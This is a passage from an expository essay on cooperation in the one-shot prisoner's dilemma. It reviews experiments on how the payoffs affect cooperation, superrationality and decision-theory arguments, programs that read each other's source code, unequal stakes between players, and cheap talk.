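Risk had small effects that were indistinguishable from zero. Temptation affected cooperation only among people who played several games. Gächter and colleagues suggest this may be because seeing T change from one game to the next drew attention to it. Greater efficiency raised cooperation in all three groups and in the preliminary experiment.

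The researchers call the finding that higher efficiency raises cooperation their most robust, but among the online workers it held only when the temptation payoff, T, was low. In the one-game study, higher efficiency raised cooperation by 14 points when T was 600 and by between 1 and 2 points when T was 800. Among the workers who played all eight games, it raised cooperation by about 10 points when T was 600 and had no effect when T was 800. Only the students responded to efficiency at both levels of T. Some of the difference between the two levels may be due to chance, since each game in Study 2 had only about 200 players, but a large temptation may cancel the effect of efficiency.

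To raise efficiency without changing the risk index, the experimenters had to lower P and S together, which halved the points a player lost by cooperating with a defector. People may have been responding to that smaller loss rather than to the higher efficiency. This seems unlikely, because raising the loss from 220 to 360 points without changing efficiency made little difference.

An older measure, Rapoport's K-index, combines all four payoffs into one number, (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.4 for the standard table. Across the two main studies, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher when K was 0.1 higher. But the index hides differences that may matter. Adding a point to both R and P in the standard table halves the gain from exploiting a cooperator and doubles the loss from cooperating with a defector, yet K stays at 0.4. Gächter and colleagues cite evidence that cooperation can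 differ between games with the same K, including *Not all Prisoner's Dilemma games are equal* (Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues, 2018).

### Why an earlier survey pointed to risk

In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found instead that risk best explained cooperation in one-shot games, while temptation best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds. She inferred that policymakers would do better to make cooperating less risky, through information campaigns or direct transfers, than to reduce temptation. Gächter and colleagues, by contrast, recommend increasing the gains from mutual cooperation.

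They reanalysed her 73 games in which people played once or met randomly changing partners. Using all 73, they reproduced her finding that an increase of 0.1 in the risk index went with 2.6 points less cooperation. But some of the games were not standard prisoner's dilemmas. In some of these, P equalled S, so a player lost nothing by cooperating with a defector. Two were games of chicken, in which S was higher than P. All these games have a risk index of zero or below, and a selfish player has less reason to defect in them. Without them, the estimate for the risk index fell to 1.4 points. In the 36 games that also met the condition 2R > T + S, it fell to less than half a point, indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for efficiency stayed at about 3 points throughout.

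The second condition may matter because raising S reduces risk but also increases the combined payoff when one player exploits the other. If that outcome already gives the pair more than mutual cooperation does, people who care about the total have an extra reason to cooperate, even with a defector.

The reanalysis is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only 36 games and its margin of error includes Mengel's original estimate. The one-game experiment is more convincing. It estimated a fall of about a tenth of a point for the same increase in risk, give or take 1.3 points. But it tested only risk indices between 0.55 and 0.90, and nobody could lose money. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* found that avoiding losses reduced cooperation in repeated games, and reported strong evidence from one-shot games, including two preregistered replications with 603 people each. Risk may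 therefore matter more when cooperating with a defector could leave a player worse off than before the game.

Other recent results raise doubts about whether efficiency affects cooperation. *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025) compared four pairs of games that differed in efficiency, and cooperation differed by at most 7 points within each pair. Whether players had a better alternative to cooperating had a much larger effect. Cooperation was around 50 percent in games where they had one and around 90 percent in games where they did not. *Coopshift* (2026), a paper about language models, cites a single-decision experiment by Struwe and colleagues on public goods, a group version of the same dilemma. They detected no effect on contributions from changing the return that each member got from a contribution.

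### Total, worst-off or equal

Charness and colleagues' results fit several explanations of what people might care about besides their own money. A higher R increases both the pair's total payoff from mutual cooperation and what the worse-off of the two gets. It also makes the equal outcome more attractive to people who dislike inequality.

In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) separated these motives by making the reward for mutual cooperation unequal. They kept T, P and S at $7, $2 and $1, and had 150 students play every game. Mutual cooperation paid both players $4 in one game, and $4 to one player and $6 to the other in another. A player whose reward is $4 in both games should cooperate more in the unequal game if they care about the total, less if they care about equality, and equally often if they care about the worse-off player.

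These players cooperated less in the unequal game (24 percent) than in the equal one (37 percent), as a dislike of inequality predicts. Players who got $6 also cooperated less when their partner got $4 (36 percent) than when both got $6 (51 percent), but all three motives predict that. When the payoffs were five times as large, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality, not the total, is the main influence on cooperation.

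Another part of their experiment makes this less certain. The same students also said what they would do if they moved second and knew the first player had cooperated.

| Mutual cooperation pays second player, first player | Cost to second player of cooperating | Second players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **$3, $3** | $4 | 30% |
| **$4, $4** | $3 | 39% |
| **$4, $6** | $3 | 35% |
| **$6, $4** | $1 | 57% |
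| **$6, $6** | $1 | 57% |

Here the cost mattered, but inequality made little difference. This suggests that unequal rewards discouraged cooperation in the simultaneous game partly by making players doubt each other. Their guesses fit this, since they thought the player who got $4 was less likely to cooperate in the unequal game (52 percent against 58). Equal rewards may make mutual cooperation the obvious goal, much as equal offers did in the experiments with binding transfers.

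The second players' choices are also evidence against the idea that people cooperate simply to raise the total payoff. When the first player had defected, cooperating cost the second player $1 and gained the first player $5, and at most 8 percent cooperated. When the first player had cooperated and mutual cooperation paid $6 each, cooperating again cost the second player $1 and gained the first player $5, but 57 percent cooperated. Most of those willing to give up $1 to benefit the other player would do so only if that player had cooperated.

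This is a problem for models in which players give the other player's payoff a fixed weight. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives how such players behave in an equilibrium where they choose at random. Raising R increases cooperation only if the weight is at least (P − S)/(T − P), which is one-fifth in Charness and colleagues' games. But a player whose weight is above one-fifth would also pay $1 to give a defector $5.

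Matthew Rabin's 1993 fairness model fits the second players better. People in this model will sacrifice money to be kind to those who are kind to them. Cooperating counts as fully kind whatever R is, so a higher R affects only the size of the sacrifice. The model fits less well with the one-game study by Gächter and colleagues, where tripling the amount a player gave up by cooperating with a cooperator, from 100 to 300 points, made no difference on average. Like the people who did respond to temptation, Schneider and Shields's students saw several games, so they may have paid unusual attention to how much they would give up.

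People may not all have the same motive. Schneider and Shields fitted a mixture of types to their data and estimated that 19 percent of players were selfish, 32 percent disliked inequality, 34 percent cared about the worse-off player and 16 percent cared about the total payoff. Leaving out the last type hardly worsened the fit. Some people may even want to do better than the other player. *Cooperation collapse in the harmony game* (2026) revisits early experiments by Scodel and Minas on a game where each player does best by cooperating, and attributes the collapse of cooperation to concern for relative payoffs.

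### Habit and limited reasoning

People might also cooperate out of habit, without caring about the other player, because in everyday life they usually meet the same people again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player would respond to a defection by defecting for ever. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). In Charness and colleagues' games this threshold falls from four-fifths when R is $3 to one-fifth when R is $6, so habits suited to repeated games would produce more cooperation as R rises. The threshold does not depend on S, which would explain why risk has so little effect.

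The games that Gächter and colleagues used have thresholds of one-quarter, one-half or three-quarters, which allows a further check. The students' cooperation rates averaged 47, 36 and 28 percent respectively, in the order that the habit explanation predicts. For the workers who played one game, the rates were about 62, 52 and 55 percent, which fits less well.

Another possibility is that people reason poorly. In *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019) model a selfish player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect and considers very few possibilities. The player imagines one result of cooperating and one of defecting, and the other's choice can differ between the two. Three of the four possible comparisons favour defection. The fourth is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection,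 and a player who happens to make that comparison cooperates. Larger differences are more likely to come to mind, so cooperation increases with R − P.

If utility is roughly proportional to money, the model's cooperation rate is about half the K-index. Its predictions therefore change with the payoffs much as real choices do, and they correlate almost perfectly with Engel and Zhurakhovska's data. But the predicted rates are much too low. For Charness and colleagues' games, the model predicts roughly 10 percent cooperation when R is $3 and a third when R is $6, while the observed rates were 23 and 60 percent.

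Some evidence does suggest that reasoning matters. Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that 37 percent of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, but only 16 percent did when they knew the other had cooperated, and 3 percent when they knew the other had defected. The model reproduces this pattern because knowing the other player's choice rules out the misleading comparison. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports that what people attend to affects whether they cooperate. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of repeated games, people leaned towards cooperation even against robots, so kindness to another person is unlikely to explain it.

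Poor reasoning can't account for all the cooperation, though. Gächter and colleagues' participants had to correctly answer eight questions about each payoff table before they could choose, and many still cooperated. In Schneider and Shields's study, second players knew what the first player had chosen and still cooperated at least as often as in the simultaneous games, contrary to Shafir and Tversky's result. The evidence on ability is mixed. Kanazawa and Fontaine found that more intelligent people cooperated less, whereas Charness and colleagues found that an extra 100 points on the SAT, an American college entrance test, went with almost 3 points more cooperation.

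### What a selfish player should do

In Charness and colleagues' experiment, 60 percent of players cooperated when R, the payoff to each player for mutual cooperation, was $6, even though cooperating earned a player $1 less than defecting whatever the other player did. Any cooperators who wanted only money made a mistake. The rest also cared about something else, so the dollar amounts were only part of their payoffs.

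A selfish player also has no reason to cooperate just because other people probably will. When R is below $6, the expected cost of cooperating in these games rises with q. Yet of the 24 players who guessed that fewer than 10 percent would cooperate, only one cooperated, while all 12 who guessed at least 90 percent did. Some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices. But people who like to return cooperation and hate to be exploited would also behave this way, because for them the game is an assurance game.

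A selfish player can profit from people who return cooperation if they see the player's choice before responding. With mutual cooperation worth $6 each, 57 percent of Schneider and Shields's second players returned cooperation and about 4 percent cooperated after a defection. A first player could expect about $3.87 from cooperating and $2.20 from defecting, so a selfish one should cooperate. With mutual cooperation worth $3 each, only 30 percent returned it. The first player could then expect $1.60 from cooperating and about $2.30 from defecting, so a selfish one should defect. In the simultaneous game, a selfish player should defect at both payoffs because the choice cannot influence the other player (leaving aside whether players who reason alike can treat their own choice as evidence about the other's).

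## Players who reason alike, and players with unequal stakes

A player's choice may be evidence of what the other player chooses, even when it cannot influence that choice. Two people who think about the same problem in the same way tend to reach the same answer. Some philosophers and mathematicians conclude that two such players should cooperate even in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and even if each cares only about their own points.

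### The argument from likeness

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. A fuller version of the argument comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*. Its steps are roughly these:

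1. Both players face the same choice with the same payoffs, and both know it.
2. Both choose by reasoning alone. A valid argument is equally compelling to everybody who understands it, so both will find the same answer.
3. Each knows that the other reasons in this way, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
4. The players will therefore make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
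5. Each prefers the 3 points from mutual cooperation to the 1 point from mutual defection, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players who satisfy these conditions superrational. He also asks whether they would do better to choose at random. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² points, which is highest when p is 1. If T is 10, however, private randomising beats mutual cooperation, and superrational players would cooperate with probability two-thirds.

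In 1983 Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends, with the standard payoffs in dollars. Each friend made one choice, which counted against all 19 others, so each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons other than expecting everyone to reason alike. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter later wished his letter to the players had stressed that they were all rational.

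One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate, which was nearly right. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. He used his own inclinations as evidence about the other players, but did not use his final choice that way.

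The last step is doubtful, because a game theorist can accept that two rational players will choose alike and still say that both will defect. In that case, mutual cooperation was never possible for them, even though both would have preferred it. Hofstadter admits that it is misleading to tell the players to choose between the two outcomes, since reasoning is supposed to determine their choice. To reach his conclusion, he needs the further principle that a player should choose whatever would be best if everybody who reasons in the same way chose it too.

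### How alike the players must be

Hofstadter's players are certain to match each other, but the argument can also work for players who are only likely to. Suppose that, whichever choice Row makes, Column makes the same one with probability r. Cooperating then gives Row rR + (1 − r)S on average, and defecting gives rP + (1 − r)T. Cooperating is better when

r(R − P) > (1 − r)(T − S).

If the players match, Row is better off having cooperated, by R − P. If they don't match, Row is better off having defected, by T − S. Solving for r gives the similarity threshold:

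r > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the right side by T − S gives 1/(1 + K), where K is the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S).

| T, R, P, S | K-index | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **5, 3, 1, 0** | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| **7, 3, 2, 1** | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| **7, 6, 2, 1** | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are the games with the lowest and highest rewards in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. A player needs to be 86 percent sure of a match in the low-reward game and 60 percent sure in the high-reward game. The blog post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a threshold of 75 percent for sentences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, the same result as the formula.

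In every prisoner's dilemma, T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one-half. When r is one-half, Column is equally likely to cooperate whether Row cooperates or defects, so Row's choice is not evidence of Column's choice.

The share of pairs who make the same choice can differ from r, the probability that Column matches whichever choice Row makes. Suppose 90 percent of people defect and pairs meet at random. Two players will match 82 percent of the time because most people defect, and this is above the threshold of 0.71 for the standard table. But Row's choice gives no information about Column's, so cooperators and defectors each have a 10 percent chance of meeting a cooperator. Cooperating yields 0.3 points on average and defecting yields 1.4.

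The safer method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, uses two probabilities: the chance that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates, and the chance that Column cooperates given that Row defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gives Row the higher expected payoff only if three times the first probability exceeds four times the second by more than 1. If Column would cooperate with a defecting Row half the time, Row is indifferent even if Column is certain to match Row's cooperation.

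It may be more natural to ask how likely Column is to think exactly as Row does. Suppose Column is Row's copy with probability s, and otherwise a stranger whose choice is unconnected to Row's. If strangers always defect, cooperating gives Row an expected payoff of 3s and defecting gives 1, so Row should cooperate when s exceeds one-third. If strangers always cooperate, s has to exceed one-half, because cooperating then means giving up the chance to exploit them. In most cases, Row should therefore cooperate even with somewhat less than an even chance of facing a copy, but a vague sense that people are similar is far from enough.

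Believing that others reason alike can also make a player less willing to cooperate. Hofstadter describes a game devised by his friend Bob Wolf, in which 20 people each sit in front of a button. Anybody who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. This is a large assurance game. If the other 19 decide independently, a player should hold back only if each of them is at least 89 percent likely to hold back. Hofstadter imagines a player who wavers slightly, infers that the others must be wavering too, becomes more worried, and finally pushes. That player makes Buresh's mistake, because if the players really do think alike, they will all push or all hold back, and holding back is plainly better.

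### Do people treat their own choice as evidence?

Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, based his theory of subjective expected relative similarity on this threshold. A player estimates how similar the other player is, treats the estimate as the probability that both will make the same choice, and cooperates if it exceeds the threshold. The estimates are subjective, so the two players may disagree about how similar they are. Fischer offers the theory both as advice and as a prediction of what people do.

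He tested it on 215 undergraduates, varying both the payoffs and how similar the other player seemed. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **Threshold 0.80** | 25% | 34% |

Both changes had the predicted effect, but the payoff effect doesn't favour this theory over others. A game with a lower threshold always has a higher K-index, and cooperation also rises with the K-index in experiments where nobody mentioned similarity. The similarity effect is better evidence, although it too has a simpler explanation. People may like those who resemble them, or expect them to be trustworthy. Somebody who enjoys returning cooperation will then cooperate more with a similar partner without treating their own choice as evidence.

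A sharper test is to tell players what the other player has done before they choose. Their own choice then tells them nothing new about the other player's, so people who cooperated only because they thought the other player was like them should switch to defecting. Shafir and Tversky found a large drop in cooperation when players were told, but Schneider and Shields found none. Some people may reason as Fischer suggests, but the evidence is too mixed to show that many do.

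### The causal objection

Under causal decision theory, a player judges an action by what it would cause. Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so Row should take Column's choice as given, and defecting is then better by 1 or 2 points. This holds even if Column is an exact replica of Row. If Row finds that it is about to cooperate, Column will probably cooperate too, but Row would still get more by defecting.

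Under evidential decision theory, the main rival, a player should choose the action they would most want to learn they had taken. Row should then use the probability that Column cooperates given each of Row's choices, which leads to the similarity threshold.

The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, but players who take only the opaque box usually end up with far more money than those who take both.

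Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* argues that the two puzzles are the same. Suppose two prisoners each have a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains $1 million only if the other prisoner cooperates. A prisoner cooperates by leaving the $1,000 behind. T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's.

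The similarity threshold for these payoffs is 0.5005. On the evidential view, taking one box is therefore the better choice even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, whereas cooperating under the standard table requires a match 71 percent of the time. This lower threshold may be why taking one box appeals to people who would never cooperate with a stranger for a few dollars.

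The equivalence doesn't settle what to do. Lewis thought that defecting was rational. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2004) starts from Lewis's equivalence and concludes that a player should take both boxes if the problem comes up once, and one box if it repeats indefinitely. Fourny (2017) connects taking both boxes with the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that a player's choice is independent of the past. A player who takes one box gives up that assumption.

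Critics, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, also argue that the problems differ significantly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason to doubt that they are the same is that a prisoner who is certain the other will make the same choice thinks only two of the four outcomes are possible. For that prisoner, the choice is between 3 points and 1, and it is hard to call that a dilemma.

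Hofstadter answers the causal objection by imagining that the other players' choices are already on the table in sealed envelopes. He compares this with a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. A person who first gets 49, checks the working and corrects it to 39 will then expect to find 39 in the envelopes. Their contents haven't changed, but the person has learned something about them. Leslie (1991) goes further and says that a person "quasi-causes" whatever an exact double does. He says that this is not true causation but is just as good for making sure that something happens.

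The arithmetic example shows that a person's conclusion can be evidence about what is in an already sealed envelope, but not that they should choose a conclusion because of what it would indicate. For instance, wanting the envelopes to contain 49 isn't a reason to answer 49.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a case that puts more pressure on the causal view. A person chooses a red or a blue voucher and sells it to a buyer who can work out from the state of the universe yesterday which colour the person was going to take. The buyer pays $10 for any voucher from someone bound to take blue and $1 for any voucher from someone bound to take red. A red voucher also brings an extra $5, so everyone who takes blue gets $10 and everyone who takes red gets $6. Causal decision theory recommends red, since nobody can change yesterday and red is worth $5 more whatever the buyer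 has worked out.

A causal decision theorist can say that the buyer is just rewarding people who are disposed to choose badly. That seems a poor reason to take red when no one who takes it ever gets more than $6. But the example is persuasive because the buyer is never wrong, and nothing like that buyer is involved when two ordinary strangers play.

The evidential view also has a problem, which Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* illustrates with a case of blackmail. A homeowner hears that the house may have termites, which would cost $1 million to deal with. A reliable predictor who knows the truth sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. Any owner who gets the letter and pays therefore has no termites. An evidential decision theorist will pay because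 paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it doesn't affect whether the termites are there.

Functional decision theory is meant to avoid both problems. Under it, a player chooses as if deciding the output of their reasoning everywhere the same reasoning occurs. A player facing a copy cooperates, because the copy runs the same reasoning. The homeowner refuses to pay, because no reasoning of theirs determines whether the house has termites. Two strangers would each need to know whether the other's choice depends on their own reasoning in this way, but Technically Exists concedes that nobody has a general method for working out which facts do. Hofstadter's friends were bright, knew they were all playing the same game, and still split 14 to 6.

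The players also need good reason to believe they are alike. A comment on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that anybody can claim to reason in the right way, get the other player to cooperate, and then defect.

### When players can read each other's strategies

A player who can inspect the other's strategy has better evidence than a claim. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, model people who may learn each other's intentions in conversation. Each player commits to a strategy, learns the other's strategy with some probability, and then acts according to their own strategy. One strategy, "nice", is to cooperate on learning that the other player also chose nice, and to defect on learning that they chose anything else.

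If players always learn each other's strategies, choosing between nice and unconditional defection in the standard game gives these payoffs:

| | Column is nice | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is nice** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row can't lose by being nice, because a nice player who faces a defector finds out and defects too. In an ordinary assurance game, by contrast, a player who cooperates alone loses something.

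The result can hold even if players only sometimes learn each other's strategy. Suppose each player learns the other's strategy with probability p, and a nice player who learns nothing cooperates. If both are nice, each gets R. A player who switches to defection gets T when the other fails to notice and P when the other notices, or (1 − p)T + pP on average. Being nice is therefore an equilibrium if p is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is one-half in the standard game and one-third with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman use. In their example, some cooperation is still possible below one-third, and at p = 0.2 both players can cooperate 36 percent of the time.

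The same formula gives the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, because the other player's discovery of a planned defection takes the place of punishment in a later round.

Bachi and colleagues cite experiments by Robert Frank on how well people can read each other. People who had talked for 30 minutes predicted each other's choices quite accurately, and those who had talked for only 10 did so less accurately. Cooperation in the model also depends on players being unable to change their strategies after the conversation. If they could, a player who learned that the other was nice would do better to defect at the last moment, even if the other had read their original intention correctly.

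A computer program can change its strategy only if somebody has written it to do so. LaVictoire and colleagues consider programs that read each other's source code before playing. The simplest solution, which J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee each proposed in the 1980s, is a program that cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, but it defects against an equivalent program whose code is slightly different.

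LaVictoire and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs.

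FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program by defecting. PrudentBot refines FairBot by adding a condition for cooperating, which is that the other program must provably defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the program that always cooperates.

FairBot and PrudentBot work because the other player does better by cooperating. A program that defects against FairBot gets 1 point, and one that provably cooperates gets 3. But the programs must exchange their code reliably, and they may need enormous computing power to find the proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational players will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They say that people's ability to read each other only faintly resembles reading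 source code.

### A dilemma without sympathy

Much of the appeal of cooperation may come from sympathy rather than any of these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that people who imagine two prisoners cannot really pretend to be selfish. They dislike the thought of cheating a partner who trusted them, so for them the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

He therefore replaces the partner with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary intelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in its universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that can also be made into paperclips. Humanity and the maximizer must work together to produce the substance. Each can try to grab extra at the end, but doing so destroys some of it.

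| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here most people really would prefer to defect against a cooperator, since doing so would save another billion lives and lose two paperclips. The usual argument for defecting applies to both sides, and if both follow it, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved.

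Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that rational players can sometimes cooperate in such a game, if each will cooperate when it expects the other to do the same. In this example, humanity would have to believe that the maximizer's decision depended on humanity's own, and appeals to fairness or friendship would be irrelevant. If the value of each outcome is proportional to the number of lives or paperclips, the similarity threshold is 0.75 for both players. Because their goals are so different, any similarity would have to be in how they make decisions.

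### Giving way to the player with more at stake

In this example, mutual cooperation means letting a billion people die for two paperclips. A reader might reasonably ask whether the maximizer should give way.

In isolation it has no reason to, since giving way would cost it two paperclips. But suppose a second human is playing a second maximizer at the same time, and this time the human has almost nothing at stake. The people in both games care about humanity, and both maximizers want the same paperclips. The losses are as follows, with the human side's loss first:

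| | Both cooperate | Only the human defects | Only the maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | nothing, 8 paperclips | 5 billion lives, nothing |
| **Second game** | 2 cents, 100 paperclips | nothing, 400 paperclips | 8 cents, nothing |

If everybody cooperates, the human side loses 2 billion lives and 2 cents, and the maximizers lose 102 paperclips. If instead the player with less at stake in each game cooperates while the other defects, the human side loses 8 cents and the maximizers lose 8 paperclips. Both sides are far better off than under mutual cooperation, without anyone having to decide how many paperclips a life is worth.

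The same reasoning can apply to two self-interested people if neither yet knows which position they will occupy. In this game the high-stakes player's payoffs come first:

| | Low-stakes player cooperates | Low-stakes player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes player cooperates** | 60, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **High-stakes player defects** | 100, 0 | 10, 0.5 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma for both players. Suppose a fair coin will decide who has the high stakes and who has the low stakes. If they agree that both will cooperate, each expects (60 + 3)/2 = 31.5 points. If they agree that the low-stakes player will cooperate and the high-stakes player will defect, each expects (100 + 0)/2 = 50 points. Before the toss, both should prefer the second agreement.

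The coin doesn't have to be fair. A player with probability h of getting the high-stakes seat expects 100h from the second agreement and 60h + 3(1 − h) from the first, so the second is better for that player if h is above 3/43, or about 7 percent. Both players prefer the second agreement as long as each has more than that chance.

Without a coin toss, the players need some other reason to think that they could have been, or will be, in each other's position. A player who knows only about the present game can't assume that a mirror-image game exists somewhere, because it is just as easy to imagine games that might make a sacrifice pointless as games that might make it worthwhile. Someone who expects to meet many dilemmas over a lifetime, with the larger stake sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, has a better reason to favour a general rule of giving way.

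### Comparing the players' points

The averages of 50 and 31.5 combine points from two different seats. Adding these points makes sense if the same person could occupy either seat and measures both sets of payoffs on one scale, such as money or that person's own utility. It doesn't make sense if the points are the utilities of two different people, because the size of each person's unit of utility is arbitrary. The low-stakes player's payoffs are exactly one-twentieth of the high-stakes player's, so multiplying them by 20 gives both players payoffs of 100, 60, 10 and 0. This doesn't change the low-stakes player's preferences, but mutual cooperation now gives the pair an average of 60 points and exploitation gives 50, so the argument for giving way no longer holds.

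The argument from likeness doesn't have this problem, because each player's threshold depends only on ratios of their own payoffs. Here it is two-thirds for both. When the thresholds differ, the players can't each apply the rule separately. Suppose Row has payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1, Column has 7, 3, 2 and 1, and each believes that the other will match their choice with probability 0.7. Row's threshold is 0.60, so Row should cooperate, but Column's is 0.86, so Column should defect. If Row knows Column's payoffs and how Column reasons, Row can foresee this and should no longer expect a match. Likeness supports mutual cooperation only if the probability of a match exceeds the higher threshold.

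The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that players who may meet in many different games should first agree on how much one player's utility counts relative to the other's, then choose the outcome with the largest weighted total in each game. In the game above, suppose each of the low-stakes player's points counts as much as w of the high-stakes player's. The weighted total is 100 if only the high-stakes player defects, 60 + 3w if both cooperate, and 5w if only the low-stakes player defects. So only the high-stakes player should defect if w is below about 13, both should cooperate if w is between about 13 and 30, and only the low-stakes player should defect if w is above 30.

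The alternative is to bargain over each game separately. John Nash's bargaining solution selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would both defect without one, their gains from mutual cooperation are 50 and 2.5, and no other outcome, or lottery between outcomes, gives a larger product. An advantage of Nash's solution is that it doesn't depend on the units in which the players measure utility. But two players who swap roles and apply it each time will average 31.5 points, when they could have averaged 50. Armstrong's rule achieves the higher average, but the players first have to agree on w, and each would like their own utility to count for more.

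### After the seats are known

Once the coin has landed, the low-stakes player has good reason to regret the agreement, because cooperating against an opponent who is going to defect yields nothing, while defecting yields half a point. Expecting the two players to choose alike gives no reason to keep the agreement either, since a low-stakes player who expects this should hope for mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 points. Without payments, there is no other plan that both would prefer to mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for this that doesn't require comparing the players' utilities. If the product of the two players' gains from exploiting a cooperator (40 × 2 = 80) is no larger than the product of their losses from being exploited (60 × 3 = 180), no pair of independent random choices gives both players more than mutual cooperation does.

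Somebody who gives way must therefore be following a rule because it was the best one to adopt before the toss. Technically Exists describes a similar case, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at reading faces finds somebody stranded in the desert and will take them to the city only if they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both refuse to pay at that point, so the driver would leave them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver would take them to the city.

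The comparison is only partly convincing. The hitchhiker who pays was rescued because the driver could foresee the payment, whereas the low-stakes player who gives way would have gained from being that sort of person only if the coin had landed the other way. The two simultaneous games with paperclip maximizers are a better case for giving way. If the players reason alike, a human who gives up 8 cents in one game may have evidence that a maximizer is giving way in the other, where billions of lives depend on it.

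Ordinary people have simpler reasons to give way. When the stakes are this unequal, a little kindness is enough. If the low-stakes player values each of the other's points at more than a thirtieth of one of their own, they do better to cooperate whatever the other does. A binding promise to pay the low-stakes player 10 points for cooperating would also work, provided points are transferable. The low-stakes player would again do better to cooperate in every case. The high-stakes player would then defect and keep 90 points, and the low-stakes player would get 10 instead of 3. Without a way to enforce the payment, the high-stakes player can only promise to return the favour one day, and the low-stakes player cannot verify that promise.

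## When a free message can be believed

A promise to return a favour is free to make, and without a court or a later meeting it binds nobody. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that these messages can still matter, because people don't always gain by lying. A false message leads the listener to make a mistake, which may hurt the speaker too.

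In their first example, Sally applies to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

### Two tests for a promise

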